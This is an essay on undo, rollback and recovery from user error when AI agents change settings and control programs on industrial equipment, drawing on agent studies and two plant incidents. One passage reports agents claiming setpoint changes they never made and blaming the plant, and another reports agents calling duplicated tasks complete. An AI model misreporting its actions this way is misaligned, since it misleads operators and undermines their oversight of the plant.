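# Undo and recovery from user error when an AI agent commands industrial equipment

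## How an AI agent commands a machine, and what undo means there

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. When those tools read and write the variables of industrial equipment, an operator can change a machine's settings, start a production sequence or order an edit to a control program by asking in ordinary language. If the operator asks for the wrong thing and the agent carries out the request correctly, someone has to reverse the result. That takes one keystroke in an office program, but in a plant it can mean restoring both the controller's settings and the physical equipment. Software can restore an old setting within a second, while the tank that the controller has been heating may stay hot for hours.

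Suppose a tank runs at 80 °C and the operator wants to raise the temperature by 2%, to 81.6 °C, but says "twenty percent" by mistake. All the components are working and the software reads the instruction correctly, so the agent sets the new target to 96 °C.

### From a sentence to the heater

The computer that runs the tank is a programmable logic controller, or PLC. It reads sensors, executes a control program and drives motors and valves in real time. It also stores a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold. A 2023 guide to securing such systems from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller, which works out a response from the reading and the setpoint. An actuator, such as a valve or a switch, then acts on the process. In the tank, the sensor is a thermometer and the actuator is a heater.

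Normally a person changes the setpoint at an operator screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface. The screen also shows the current state of the process and its history. The control system behind the screen has interlocks, which are rules that block an action while a specified condition is unsafe. For example, an interlock can keep the heater off while the tank is empty.

An AI agent gives operators another way to command a machine. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) built an agent on a test rig with a Siemens PLC and four variables, and later moved it to a spray-coating machine that takes spoken orders. Along with the operator's words, the language model receives the credentials for connecting to the machine and a dictionary of each variable's name, address and data type. Its three tools read a variable, overwrite it with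 a given value ("Set temperature to 80 °C"), or adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, which keeps the calculation predictable and makes it possible to use smaller models.

For the tank, the model only makes a single function call to adjust the temperature setpoint by 20 percent. The function calculates the new setpoint, 96, from the old one, 80, and sends it to the PLC through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets software read and write variables on machines from different makers. The PLC runs an OPC UA server, and the agent's tool connects to it as a client.

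Under the standard, which the OPC Foundation publishes, the server does not answer until it has written the value or determined that it cannot. If it can write only to an intermediate system and cannot verify whether the device accepted the value, it should return a success code that marks the write as unverified. A server must also reject a value of the wrong data type. This keeps text out of a temperature field but does not stop a mistaken 96, which is a valid number. On the test rig, the temperature was a whole-number variable, which could have held the mistaken 96 but not the intended 81.6, so the tank in the example needs a variable that accepts decimals.

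The PLC then compares the measured temperature of 80 °C with the setpoint of 96 °C and turns up the heat. An interlock that cuts the heater at, say, 120 °C would not trip at these temperatures. Other setpoints may also change, because engineers often nest control loops so that the output of one determines the setpoint of another. Changing the tank's setpoint could therefore raise the target of a steam-flow loop that the agent never sent a command to.

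Meanwhile the tool's result goes back to the model, which writes a reply such as "I raised the temperature by 20%". The tank is still close to 80 °C at that moment, and the reply reflects only a successful write. The agent can check the variable with its reading tool, but reading back the setpoint confirms only that the controller now holds 96.

Other designs put more software between the agent and the machine. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) ran a physical production system with a manager agent, which turns a user's task into a plan, and operator agents, which each control one module by calling functions such as "run this conveyor forward for a set time". The functions belong to a digital twin, a software model of the plant that is updated with live data. In Xia's later dissertation, *Integrating Large Language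 Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin supplies the agent with the current state of the equipment and translates the agent's output into operations. Xia lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as one limit of the approach.

### Undo in office software, and the words a plant needs

Undo developed in text editors and programming tools. Researchers at Brown University put it into an editing system that they began developing in 1968, and Warren Teitelman had built it into a Lisp programming environment by 1971. Apple later made it the first command in the Macintosh's Edit menu. The program keeps a journal of changes and the values they replaced, and undo copies those values back. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, published by Dr. Dobb's, the database researcher credited Teitelman's undo log with inspiring part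 of the theory of database transactions. He also said that the method works only if the actions are reversible, and that it is really hard to undo drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

Undo in office software also assumes that the program has sole control over all the state it changes, though users rarely have reason to notice this. The document is held in the word processor, usually nobody else edits it between the error and the undo, and deleted text stays the same while the user decides whether to restore it. An agent in a plant has sole control over very little of what it changes. The settings are stored in the PLC, where a colleague at the operator screen or another program may alter them a minute later, and the tank keeps heating or cooling regardless of what the journal contains.

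Undo was incomplete even in office software. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) found that switching to outline view in Microsoft Word 5.1 disabled undo for whatever the user had just done. They worried more that people who can nearly always undo take more risks, and that some of them will then make an irreversible error they would have avoided without undo. They supported this with reasoning and a word processor example, and did not measure how much more risk users take, but the argument seems to apply to industrial equipment too. An operator whose undo button restores every setpoint could easily come to believe that it also restores the plant itself.

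Dix and colleagues treat undo as the user's intention rather than a function of the system. In that sense, *undo* is a request to reverse an action by any mechanism. *Rollback* is one such mechanism, which restores stored settings, programs or data to earlier recorded values.

*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse exactly. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) gives the example of correcting an employee's underpayment with another transaction that pays the difference. He classed operations on real devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings, as actions that no system can undo. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) applied compensation to long database jobs. They split each job into a sequence of smaller transactions. If the job cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed part.

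*Fallback* hands control to a simpler, trusted controller or to a person, or brings the machine to a safe stop. It does not reverse anything, but it limits further harm while people decide what to do.

An operator who tells the agent to undo the change to the tank might therefore need a rollback of the setpoint to 80, cooling water as compensation, and manual control while someone inspects the contents. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, design guidance for AI products, recommends that users be able to reverse an AI system's automated actions, but warns that correcting the system might be inefficient, dangerous or disruptive in some contexts, such as driving a car. A chemical batch halfway through a reaction looks like another such context.

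### Four things a command can change

How much undo can reverse depends on whether the command changed the agent's own record of events, the settings, the control program or the physical process.

The agent's software does control the record of events. In the system that Xia and colleagues built, every event goes into a shared log with a timestamp, and each agent bases its next decision on the latest relevant entries and its picture of the current state. Deleting an entry is easy but usually a bad idea. If software erased the change to 96 °C, the agent would choose its next action without a record of why the tank is hot. Undo should instead add an entry to the log, following a bookkeeping rule that Gray recalls: never alter the books, but annotate the error and enter a correction.

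Settings come closest to the office case, because a tool can write the old value back if someone has kept it. The opposite command will not recover it, since lowering 96 °C by 20% gives 76.8 °C, not the original 80 °C. OPC UA does not restore the old value either. Under its specification, a server may carry out some of the writes in a request and fail at others, and "Rollback is the responsibility of the Client." The client here is the agent's own tooling, and the three tools that Hofmann and colleagues supply do not include an undo. An operator would have to remember the original setpoint, or the model would have to find it in the conversation.

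Agents now change control programs too. Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, adapts existing logic and creates test routines, according to the company's *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*. Undoing such a change means reinstalling an earlier version of the program. This is harder than restoring a number because a program also tracks its place in a sequence, and the earlier version may not be able to handle a machine that the new one left halfway through a step.

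The physical process has no stored earlier version. Xia and colleagues give an example that shows this, though they use it to illustrate something else. A single bit in a PLC changes from 0 to 1. At the field device, this means "motor on"; one level up, it means that a workpiece has begun to move; and in production planning, it means that a logistics task has started. Setting the bit back to 0 stops the motor, but the workpiece remains where the conveyor left it, and the planning system may still count the task as under way. In the tank example, restoring the setpoint to 80 °C makes the PLC turn down the heater, but the tank still has to lose the extra heat, and whatever 96 °C did to the contents remains. Physical effects vary widely in how reversible they are, from a warm tank to a drilled hole.

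### Whose error it was

The operator's "twenty" is a user error because a person gave the wrong instruction. Approving a wrong action that the agent proposes would also be a user error. If the operator had said "two percent" and the agent had still set 96 °C, that would have been an agent error, because the agent would have acted wrongly on a correct instruction.

User errors include slips and mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. His examples include slips of the tongue, such as his own "reputation" for "representation". He excludes errors in choosing the goal. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls those errors mistakes, meaning that the person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Saying "twenty" for "two" is a slip, but the same words would have been a mistake if the operator had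 wanted 96 °C in the false belief that the recipe called for it. The HSE cautions that real cases do not always fit neatly into these categories. It recommends training on good procedures for mistakes and better design for slips, which training cannot eliminate.

A slip and an agent error can look identical to the operator. A later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, describes slips as cases where the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it, and an operator whose agent set 96 °C on hearing "two percent" would experience the same thing. Investigators can tell the two apart only by comparing the instruction with the tool call. After a slip, the instruction and the call match, so a check that the agent did as it was told will pass. Where operators speak their commands, investigators also need the audio, because a transcript cannot show whether the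 operator or the speech recognition produced the "twenty".

The kind of error also affects how soon anyone asks for undo. Norman observed that people catch many slips as they make them, and a spoken reply of "I raised the temperature by 20%" gives the operator another chance to catch one. An operator who is mistaken about the recipe will hear the same reply as confirmation that the agent did what they wanted, and may not ask for undo until the product is visibly wrong.

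The type of error also affects what to restore. After the slip, the operator still wants 81.6 °C, so even a perfect rollback to 80 °C doesn't complete the original task. After the mistake about the recipe, 80 °C may have been right all along, but someone has to check the recipe to find out.

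## How an instruction becomes the wrong machine action

Saying "twenty" for "two" is one of several ways a command can go wrong between the operator's intention and the heater. The table lists the main ones in roughly the order they can occur. Each example starts with the tank at 80 °C.

| What goes wrong | Example | Whose error | What would reveal it in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | The operator asks for 96 °C, wrongly believing that the recipe calls for it | User | Nothing |
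| The wording | The operator says "twenty percent" instead of "two percent" | User | The percentage or the new setpoint |
| The machine or variable | Tank 2 heats up instead of tank 1 | User if the operator named the wrong tank, otherwise agent | The name of the tank |
| The unit | The operator wants 10 °C more, but the agent adds 10% and sets 88 °C | Agent if the operator said "degrees", shared if they said only "ten" | The unit or the new setpoint |
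| The sign | The operator asks for 10 °C less, but the agent sets 90 °C | Agent | The direction or the new setpoint |
| Absolute or relative | The operator asks for 30 °C, but the agent adds 30 °C and sets 110 °C | Agent | The new setpoint |
| Repetition | The agent applies a 20% increase twice and sets 115.2 °C | Agent, or user if the operator repeats the order because the tank still reads 80 °C | The new setpoint |

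If the agent replied "I raised the temperature by 20%", the operator could notice the slip in the wording, but not a repetition or the wrong tank. A reply such as "Tank 1: setpoint changed from 80 °C to 96 °C" would let the operator notice every error in the table except the wrong aim, if the reply is accurate and the operator knows roughly what number to expect.

### Fifty commands on a Siemens controller

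Hofmann and colleagues measured how often agents make such errors on a test rig with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. They had GPT-5 Chat write 50 commands and reviewed them. Fifteen commands changed one variable, 15 changed two, 10 changed three and 10 changed all four. Five models received the commands one after another, and a command counted as correct only if every variable it affected ended up with the right value.

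GPT-5 mini carried out 49 of the 50 correctly, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 48 each. Two open-weight models, which a company can run on its own computers, managed 45 each. The failures break down as follows:

| Error | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | gpt-oss:20b | Qwen3:32b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool run twice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Verb misread | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
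| Tool misused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asked for confirmation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Failed commands** | **2** | **1** | **2** | **5** | **5** | **15** |

The errors add up to 16 because GPT-5 made two of them on the same command.

Most of the sign errors were lost minus signs. The tool for relative changes takes a single number, so the model has to turn "reduce by 10" into −10. When told "Reduce speed by 10 and write 'Reset' in tf2", GPT-5 passed 10 to the tool and the motor sped up. A lost minus sign changes the value in the wrong direction and leaves it off its target by twice the requested change. Separate tools for raising and lowering a value would probably prevent this, though Hofmann and colleagues did not test them.

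In every case of a misread verb or misused tool, the agent confused absolute with relative changes. Told to "drop motorspeed 5", GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 instead of lowering it by 5. Told to "adjust motorspeed to 30", gpt-oss:20b added 30. These were agent errors, but the loose wording of "drop motorspeed 5" probably contributed to the first.

Four of the five models failed on the 48th command. GPT-5 nano misread the verb, both open-weight models got a sign wrong, and GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation. The scoring counted that question as a failure, GPT-5 mini's only one, although in a plant it would have been by far the best of the four responses.

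All of the wrong actions were valid commands. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, cites a list of seven common errors in calling tools. Some, such as an invented function name or an argument of the wrong type, usually make the call fail, so the machine does nothing. The list also includes wrong values and repeated calls, which succeed, as the mistaken 96 °C command did.

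### Relative commands and repeated ones

Given "Increase speed by 20 and set tf2 = 'Done'", Qwen3:32b ran both tools twice, probably because it misinterpreted the first result when it appeared in the conversation. The motor speed rose by 40 instead of 20. The text field was unaffected because the second call wrote the same value.

Engineers call an action *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the tank to 96 °C is idempotent, but raising its setpoint by 20% is not. A second 20% increase would take the setpoint from 96 °C to 115.2 °C, still below the 120 °C at which the interlock in the earlier example cuts the heater.

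Relative commands also carry an earlier error forward, because they start from the current value. Suppose nobody notices that the tank is set to 96 °C instead of 81.6 °C, and the operator later asks the agent to lower it by 5 °C. The agent correctly sets 91 °C, but the operator expects 76.6 °C, so the tank is still 14.4 °C too hot. A percentage change would make the gap larger or smaller without closing it. An absolute command such as "Set the temperature to 75 °C" would remove it. After several relative commands, someone looking for the original error may have to trace back through several correctly executed actions.

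Hofmann and colleagues met this problem in their test, because each command started from the values the last one had left. They counted a later command as correct if the adjustment was right, even when the resulting value was wrong. That is a fair way to score how a model handles single commands, but getting 48 out of 50 commands correct does not mean the machine ended up with the right settings.

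Newer models rarely repeat an action when they can check whether it has already happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine models tasks in simulated office services, such as billing and email, and made some requests fail. Sometimes the service carried out the request but its acknowledgement got lost. Six frontier models, told to do everything exactly once, repeated the action in only 0.5% of these cases, because they usually looked for the result before trying again. If the first request was still on its way when they looked, they repeated it in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases. Across all models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

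Li did not test machines, but a plant network can also lose an acknowledgement. If an agent asks for a 20% increase in a tank's temperature setpoint and receives no acknowledgement, it can read the current setpoint. A value of 96 °C confirms the increase only if the agent also has the earlier setpoint of 80 °C. A safer tool would calculate the 96 °C target once and resend that value if necessary. Resending it does no harm unless a colleague has changed the setpoint in the meantime.

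### Unclear orders and wrong variables

Operators also give orders that fit more than one action. Agents should then ask which is meant, but current agents do so unreliably. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents made changes without asking first in 192 of 495 runs (39%) on office-style tasks that required a question. Unnecessary questions are a nuisance too. On clear tasks, the models ended with a question instead of doing the work in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs.

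Whether an agent asks for clarification seems to depend on which part of the instruction is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents managing software systems ask more often as the target becomes less clear, but not consistently more often as the user's aim becomes vaguer. A missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates. If the same holds in a plant, an agent that controls two tanks is fairly likely to ask which one to heat, but may guess how much "a bit hotter" is. Agents seem to handle ambiguous verbs even worse. In five cases that *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes, the instruction contained a verb with two practical meanings, and no model pointed this out to the user.

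Hofmann's rig was a limited test of whether agents choose the right machine or variable, because it had only one machine and four variables with distinct names. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) used a real air-handling plant with 42 named measurements and setpoints. Agents were asked to interpret readings or diagnose faults in situations replayed from the plant's records. Some received only PLC addresses and raw numbers, while others also received names and units. With names and units, the share of trials in which the agent avoided the most tempting misjudgment rose by 55 percentage points, a larger gain than from any other added information. Names alone were not always enough, since one humidity sensor's label suggested the wrong location. A written description of the sensors and of how the equipment fits together added another 20 points.

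The same researchers then let agents change setpoints on the live plant, behind software that rejected any command outside preset limits. Of 61 commands, 15 targeted a setpoint that was not permitted in that run. That count overstates the number of wrong choices, because the agents had to discover the permitted setpoint from the rejections. Eleven of the 15 targeted the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

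### From the test rig to a spray-coating machine

After the test, Hofmann and colleagues connected their agent to a machine in which a robot arm sprays a polymer coating onto cable bundles. The machine's settings include the coating length, the speed, the nozzle distance and two pressures. The model can also read each setting's current, minimum and maximum values. Another variable starts whole sequences, such as applying the coating or wiping the nozzle.

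The operator speaks, mostly in German. One model transcribes the speech, a second chooses the tool calls and writes the answer, and a third reads the answer aloud. "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" produces two calls. The first raises the speed by 20%, and the second writes "Apply Coating" to the variable that starts sequences. The robot begins coating as soon as the PLC passes on the second call, so an operator who said the wrong percentage would have much less time to react than with the tank. The design also has no safety check between the model and the controller, as Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) note in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, so nothing there tests whether the command suits the machine's current state.

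Hofmann and colleagues give no error counts for the spray-coating machine, and the results from the test rig do not transfer to it easily. The deployed model has 8 billion parameters, fewer than either open-weight model in the test. The test used typed commands, so it did not cover speech recognition errors. An AI model wrote those commands, and each one matched what the imaginary operator wanted, so the test did not cover user error either. With only 50 commands per model, the difference between 48 and 49 correct means little. All five models date from 2025.

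More recent agents do well on routine work. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated factory of six modules through OPC UA. They tried three ways of organizing the agents, and all three completed five ordinary production tasks in all ten runs. Success rates averaged 87% to 93% over nine tasks, some of which involved hidden defects in parts or equipment. Most of the tools carried out complete actions, such as loading or inspecting a part, so the agents had fewer numbers and signs to get wrong.

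For comparison, in the 2024 study by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right command in 81 of 100 situations before any extra training. It was right in every routine situation but in only 41% of those its instructions did not cover. They concluded that a model with less than 100% accuracy is not fully reliable for direct control, and suggested that it could propose actions for a person to approve. Neither study tested what happens when the user asks for the wrong thing, so the rate of user error with these agents remains unknown.

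### When the reply is wrong

An operator can rely on the agent's reply to catch an error only if the reply is true. In at least 4 of the 14 live runs by Joo and Kim, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one run, it sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values that it claimed to have read back. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

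With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in what the agent had just seen. With gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant at every turn, 4% to 19% were unsupported.

This suggests that ordinary code, rather than the model, should fill in the machine's name and the old and new values from the record of the write. Hofmann and colleagues scored the variables but not the replies, so their results do not show how often an operator would have learned of a lost minus sign.

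### Errors in edited programs

An agent that edits a control program can damage lines that nobody asked it to touch. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, studied this with a company that builds production systems and programs its robot arms in RAPID, a language from the manufacturer ABB. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the company's coding rules, a few worked examples and 1,720 existing movement routines to edit. The model produced ten versions of each edit, and a program based on the company's rules checked them. With English prompts, the results were:

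| Requested edit | At least one of ten versions correct | All ten correct | Typical errors when all ten failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one argument, such as the speed | 99.4% | 74% | Changing other arguments to match a long position name |
| Add a movement at an offset from a position | 92% | 40% | Altering the original instruction or adding unnecessary ones |
| Reverse the movement | 84% | 53% | Mishandling the extra step needed around the robot's home position |

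The paper calls the first column of percentages "accuracy". An operator who asks for one edit normally gets one version, and the chance that it is correct lies between the two columns. German prompts reduced the share with all ten correct to 19% for added movements and 28% for reversals. The requests were clear, so these were agent errors. A reply of "I changed the speed" could be true but omit a second change, which the operator would find only by comparing the old and new programs.

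Reference material reduces errors in generated programs but does not eliminate them. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote new RAPID programs. Without documentation, only one of five programs passed a check of its content, and typical faults included instructions that do not exist in RAPID. With access to ABB's manual and 106 working examples, all 21 programs had a valid structure. A further review of ten programs from the full system flagged four for faults such as a missing tool or excessive speed.

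One of their cases resembles a relative command that starts from the wrong value. A robot released boxes 100 mm tall with its suction cup at an offset of 40 mm, and the program reused that offset for boxes 200 mm tall, which needed 140 mm. The code was valid and the robot could reach every position. The fault appeared only when the simulated robot could not release a taller box because the program had placed the suction cup inside it.

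## Why faults appear only in operation, and how one error causes others

The robot program with the wrong offset looked correct until the simulated robot tried to release a taller box. It contained a *latent fault*, which is already present but appears only under particular operating conditions. An operator can create one through an agent without any sign of trouble, because the agent can change settings and code that the plant is not using at the time.

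Suppose the tank is running recipe A when the operator, meaning to raise the temperature in recipe B by 2%, again says "twenty" to the agent. Recipe B also calls for 80 °C, so the agent stores 96 °C for it, but nothing heats up. If the operator overlooks the number in the agent's reply, nobody will see the effect until the plant next runs recipe B, perhaps weeks later and on another shift.

### What a check can miss

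A trial run of one recipe doesn't show whether a setting will work for another, and a trial at low output says little about high output. A reactor that already needs its cooling valve 60% open at half production may well run short of cooling at full production. A setting can therefore work in a trial and still fail when the plant changes recipe or raises output.

Wear changes the equipment after the check. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a chemical reactor in which deposits (fouling) gradually reduced heat transfer to the cooling jacket. The controller kept opening the cooling valve, but the temperature passed the safety threshold even with the cooling at its maximum. The reactor became stable again only at a lower feed rate. The old rate had been right for a clean reactor, and nobody had changed it as deposits built up.

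A test can end before a slow process has a visible effect. A liquid may look unchanged after ten minutes at 96 °C but thicken after six hours, when the person who ran the test is no longer there to see it.

A simulation can cover these conditions in advance only if someone has included them. *Reversible Computation vs. Runtime Adaptation in Industrial IoT Systems* (Attard, Bugeja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that assembles computer chips, where dust particles are too complex to model and wear and human negligence are hard to predict. Smaller companies often cannot afford to model every eventuality, and engineers can analyze some properties of a system only while it runs. This argument rests on a hypothetical factory rather than a measurement, but Vyas and colleagues met the same limit in their own system, where the digital twin could test a proposed action only against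 faults that someone had modeled beforehand.

When a latent fault stops production, staff have to find it among more familiar causes. University West's *We are working more systematically on unplanned production stops today* (2025), which describes a Swedish research project with the machinery maker Husqvarna, lists software updates as causes alongside broken tools, defective material, wear and human error. It also reports that urgent interruptions commonly take up 80% of maintenance work. A technician under that pressure will probably inspect the heater before reading three weeks of conversations with an agent.

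### How long to keep the old version

A simple calculation shows how long a fault can stay hidden. Assume that the plant runs recipe B at random times, on average once in 30 days, and that the fault shows the first time it does. The chance that the fault shows within *t* days is then

P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/30)

where exp(−*t*/30) is the chance that nobody runs the recipe in that time. For 7 days the result is 1 − exp(−7/30), or about 21%. For 90 days it is about 95%.

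These are also the chances that the old version will still exist when someone needs it:

| Time the plant keeps the old version | Fault shows while the old version exists | Fault shows too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 97% |
| 7 days | 21% | 79% |
| 30 days | 63% | 37% |
| 90 days | 95% | 5% |
| 138 days | 99% | 1% |

A plant that deletes old versions after a week would thus lose the last good one too early in about four cases out of five. To still have it in 95% of cases, the plant has to keep old versions for about three times the average interval between triggers, plus the time people need to trace the fault. If the trigger occurs once a year on average, that means about three years plus the tracing time.

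Restoring the latest backup usually doesn't remove the fault, because a nightly backup copies whatever the controller holds, including the mistaken 96 °C. The first backup runs within a day of the change, and in at least 97% of cases the fault hasn't shown by then. The restoration will succeed, but the tank will overheat again. The last backup from before the change is the useful one, but it may lie dozens of backups back, so it makes sense to save a labeled copy immediately before each change by the agent.

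By the same arithmetic, a week without trouble is only weak evidence that a change is sound. If one change in ten contains a fault of this kind, seven days without trouble reduce the chance that a given change is faulty only from 10% to 8%. After 90 days without trouble, the chance is about 0.5%.

All these figures hold only if triggers occur at random and at a steady average rate, which real ones often don't. If the plant runs recipe B on the first of every month, the fault will certainly appear within a month. If only a heat wave overloads the cooling, a change made in October can look safe all winter, and 90 days without a fault are almost no evidence that it is safe. Wear makes a trigger more likely over time. Production records can show how often the plant runs each recipe, but for rare combinations of load, weather and worn parts, the average interval is mostly a guess.

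### The recovery window

Once a wrong command affects the process, there is a limited time to get back to a *functional state*, meaning a condition in which equipment, settings and control program work together as intended. The *recovery window* is the time during which people or software can still do this. Recovery succeeds only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(restore) < *t*(irreversible)

where the right-hand side is the time from the start of the effect until it becomes irreversible.

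Suppose a tank's contents spoil at 90 °C and the heater warms them by 0.5 °C a minute. If they start at 80 °C, they spoil after 20 minutes. An operator notices the wrong number in the agent's reply after one minute and takes two more to decide what to do. Writing the old setpoint back takes a second, but the hot heating jacket keeps warming the contents at nearly the same rate for another four minutes. The contents warm for about seven minutes in total, so the batch doesn't spoil.

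If the operator misses the number and reacts only to a high-temperature alarm at 88 °C, 16 minutes have already passed. Two minutes to decide and four for the jacket bring the total to 22, so the batch is lost even though the alarm worked and the operator responded promptly. An alarm at 84 °C would leave enough time but cause more false alarms. The time to restore has to include the time the process itself takes to recover. If it included only the second it takes to write the setpoint, the operator would seem to have had two minutes to spare.

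For recipe B, the physical window opens when the tank starts to heat, not when the agent stores the number. The weeks in between cause no physical harm, but they count against the limited time the plant keeps the old version, and people forget the change. Someone who sees the tank overheat will therefore need longer to decide what to undo.

Agents can shorten part of this total time. Vyas and colleagues had them respond to equipment faults, such as a failed pump, in simulations of a four-tank mixing rig and a reactor. Runs averaged between 33 and 52 seconds, depending on the model and the plant, including the time to test each proposed action in simulation. That is fast enough for a slow batch process, but the researchers rule out this approach where a response is needed within milliseconds. The spray-coating robot leaves little time to choose and test a response.

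Those times are weaker evidence about noticing a user's error, because the agents in the test received a diagnosis of the fault from other software. A wrong setpoint may not look like a fault. If someone mistakenly sets a tank to 96 °C and it reaches that temperature, a monitor that compares the temperature with the setpoint will find no difference.

### How one wrong setpoint spreads

An error can also spread before anyone notices it. Suppose this time that the contents tolerate 96 °C and that the tank feeds a reactor, which shares its cooling water with a condenser. The operator's "twenty percent" could then have these effects:

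1. The agent raises the tank's setpoint, and hotter liquid flows into the reactor.
2. The reactor becomes too warm, although nobody has changed its settings.
3. The reactor's controller opens its cooling valve. This leaves less water for the condenser, which overheats, and an interlock stops the feed pump. With its outflow blocked, the tank begins to fill.
4. Within a few minutes the operators receive alarms for high reactor temperature, low cooling-water pressure, high condenser temperature, a stopped pump and a high tank level. There is no alarm for the tank's temperature, because it matches the setpoint.
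5. The operators conclude that the cooling water has failed. They start a standby water pump, lower the reactor's setpoint and send a technician to inspect a main pump that works perfectly.

Up to the fourth step, the error spreads physically, through liquid, heat and automatic reactions. Each controller and interlock works as designed. Vyas and colleagues describe process plants as tightly coupled flows of energy, materials and information, in which even small disturbances can spread from one part to another. They also warn of alarm floods, in which many alarms in rapid succession overwhelm operators.

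In the fifth step, the error spreads through decisions. Physical disturbances follow pipes, cables and conveyors, so a plant drawing shows where to look for them, but decisions can affect equipment with no physical connection to the tank. Their effects also remain after the original error is corrected. If someone restores the wrong setpoint to 80 °C, the feed to the reactor will cool again, unless the heat has done lasting damage. The reactor's lowered setpoint and the standby pump will stay as the operators left them, and the reactor may become too cold. To return the plant to a functional state, someone has to reverse the corrections as well as the error.

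Agents add decisions to this chain and can make them faster. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that when an agent makes an unverified assumption at the second step of a task, its later steps build on it, and the agent typically leaves no record of what it did not know. They write about agents in general, but the problem could easily be worse in a plant where several agents base their decisions on a shared log, as in Xia and colleagues' system. If one agent guesses at a cause and logs "cooling pump failed", the others may treat the guess as fact. An entry such as "cooling-water pressure low, cause unknown" would do less harm.

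An agent's mistaken belief can also mislead people. In Joo and Kim's live runs, an agent blamed the plant when its own commands had not been sent. A technician who believed it would have looked for a defect in working equipment.

### Milford Haven, 1994

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows the later steps of such a cascade. On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

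HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve at the outlet of a process vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which carried it toward the flare, where the refinery burns off excess gas. A drum on the way to the flare overfilled, and its outlet pipe broke.

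The operators therefore had a wrong picture of the plant, and the control room made it hard to correct. The screens did not give them the overview of the process they needed, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion they received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out its cause and act on it in that time. HSE also criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Like the corrections in the tank example, these attempts were based on a wrong picture, and they gave the physical fault more time to grow.

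Some of the causes predated the storm. The company had not maintained its equipment and instruments adequately, and it had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. One modification affected the system that pumped liquid out of the flare drum. The modified system's weakness mattered little while the drum received only small amounts of liquid, but it became critical when the drum had to take far more. It was a latent fault, like the wrong number in recipe B but on a much larger scale.

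Milford Haven is only a partial test of the account, because a storm, rather than a mistaken command, started the disturbance. But it shows that a long window does little to help operators who don't know what is wrong. They had hours, but for most of that time they could not see that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it.

An AI agent with access to the same control system would have read the same false "open" signal, no matter how often it checked. To discover the error, the agent or the operators would have had to compare the signal with separate measurements, such as the level in the vessel and the flow out of it.

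### Oldsmar, 2021

The incident at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, was much closer to the tank example because it began with a single wrong setpoint. The plant supplies about 15,000 customers and adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control the water's acidity. At 1:30 pm on February 5, 2021, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), someone changed the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The software accepted the number because the plant allowed a wide range of settings to suit the varying makeup of the local groundwater.

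An operator saw the change on the screen and reversed it at once. City officials estimated that the extra lye would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, later said the whole incident lasted two minutes. Even five minutes would have been less than half a percent of the shorter estimate, so there was far more time than needed to undo the change. The error also had no time to spread through the plant. *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, says that staff corrected the dose before the control software raised an alarm.

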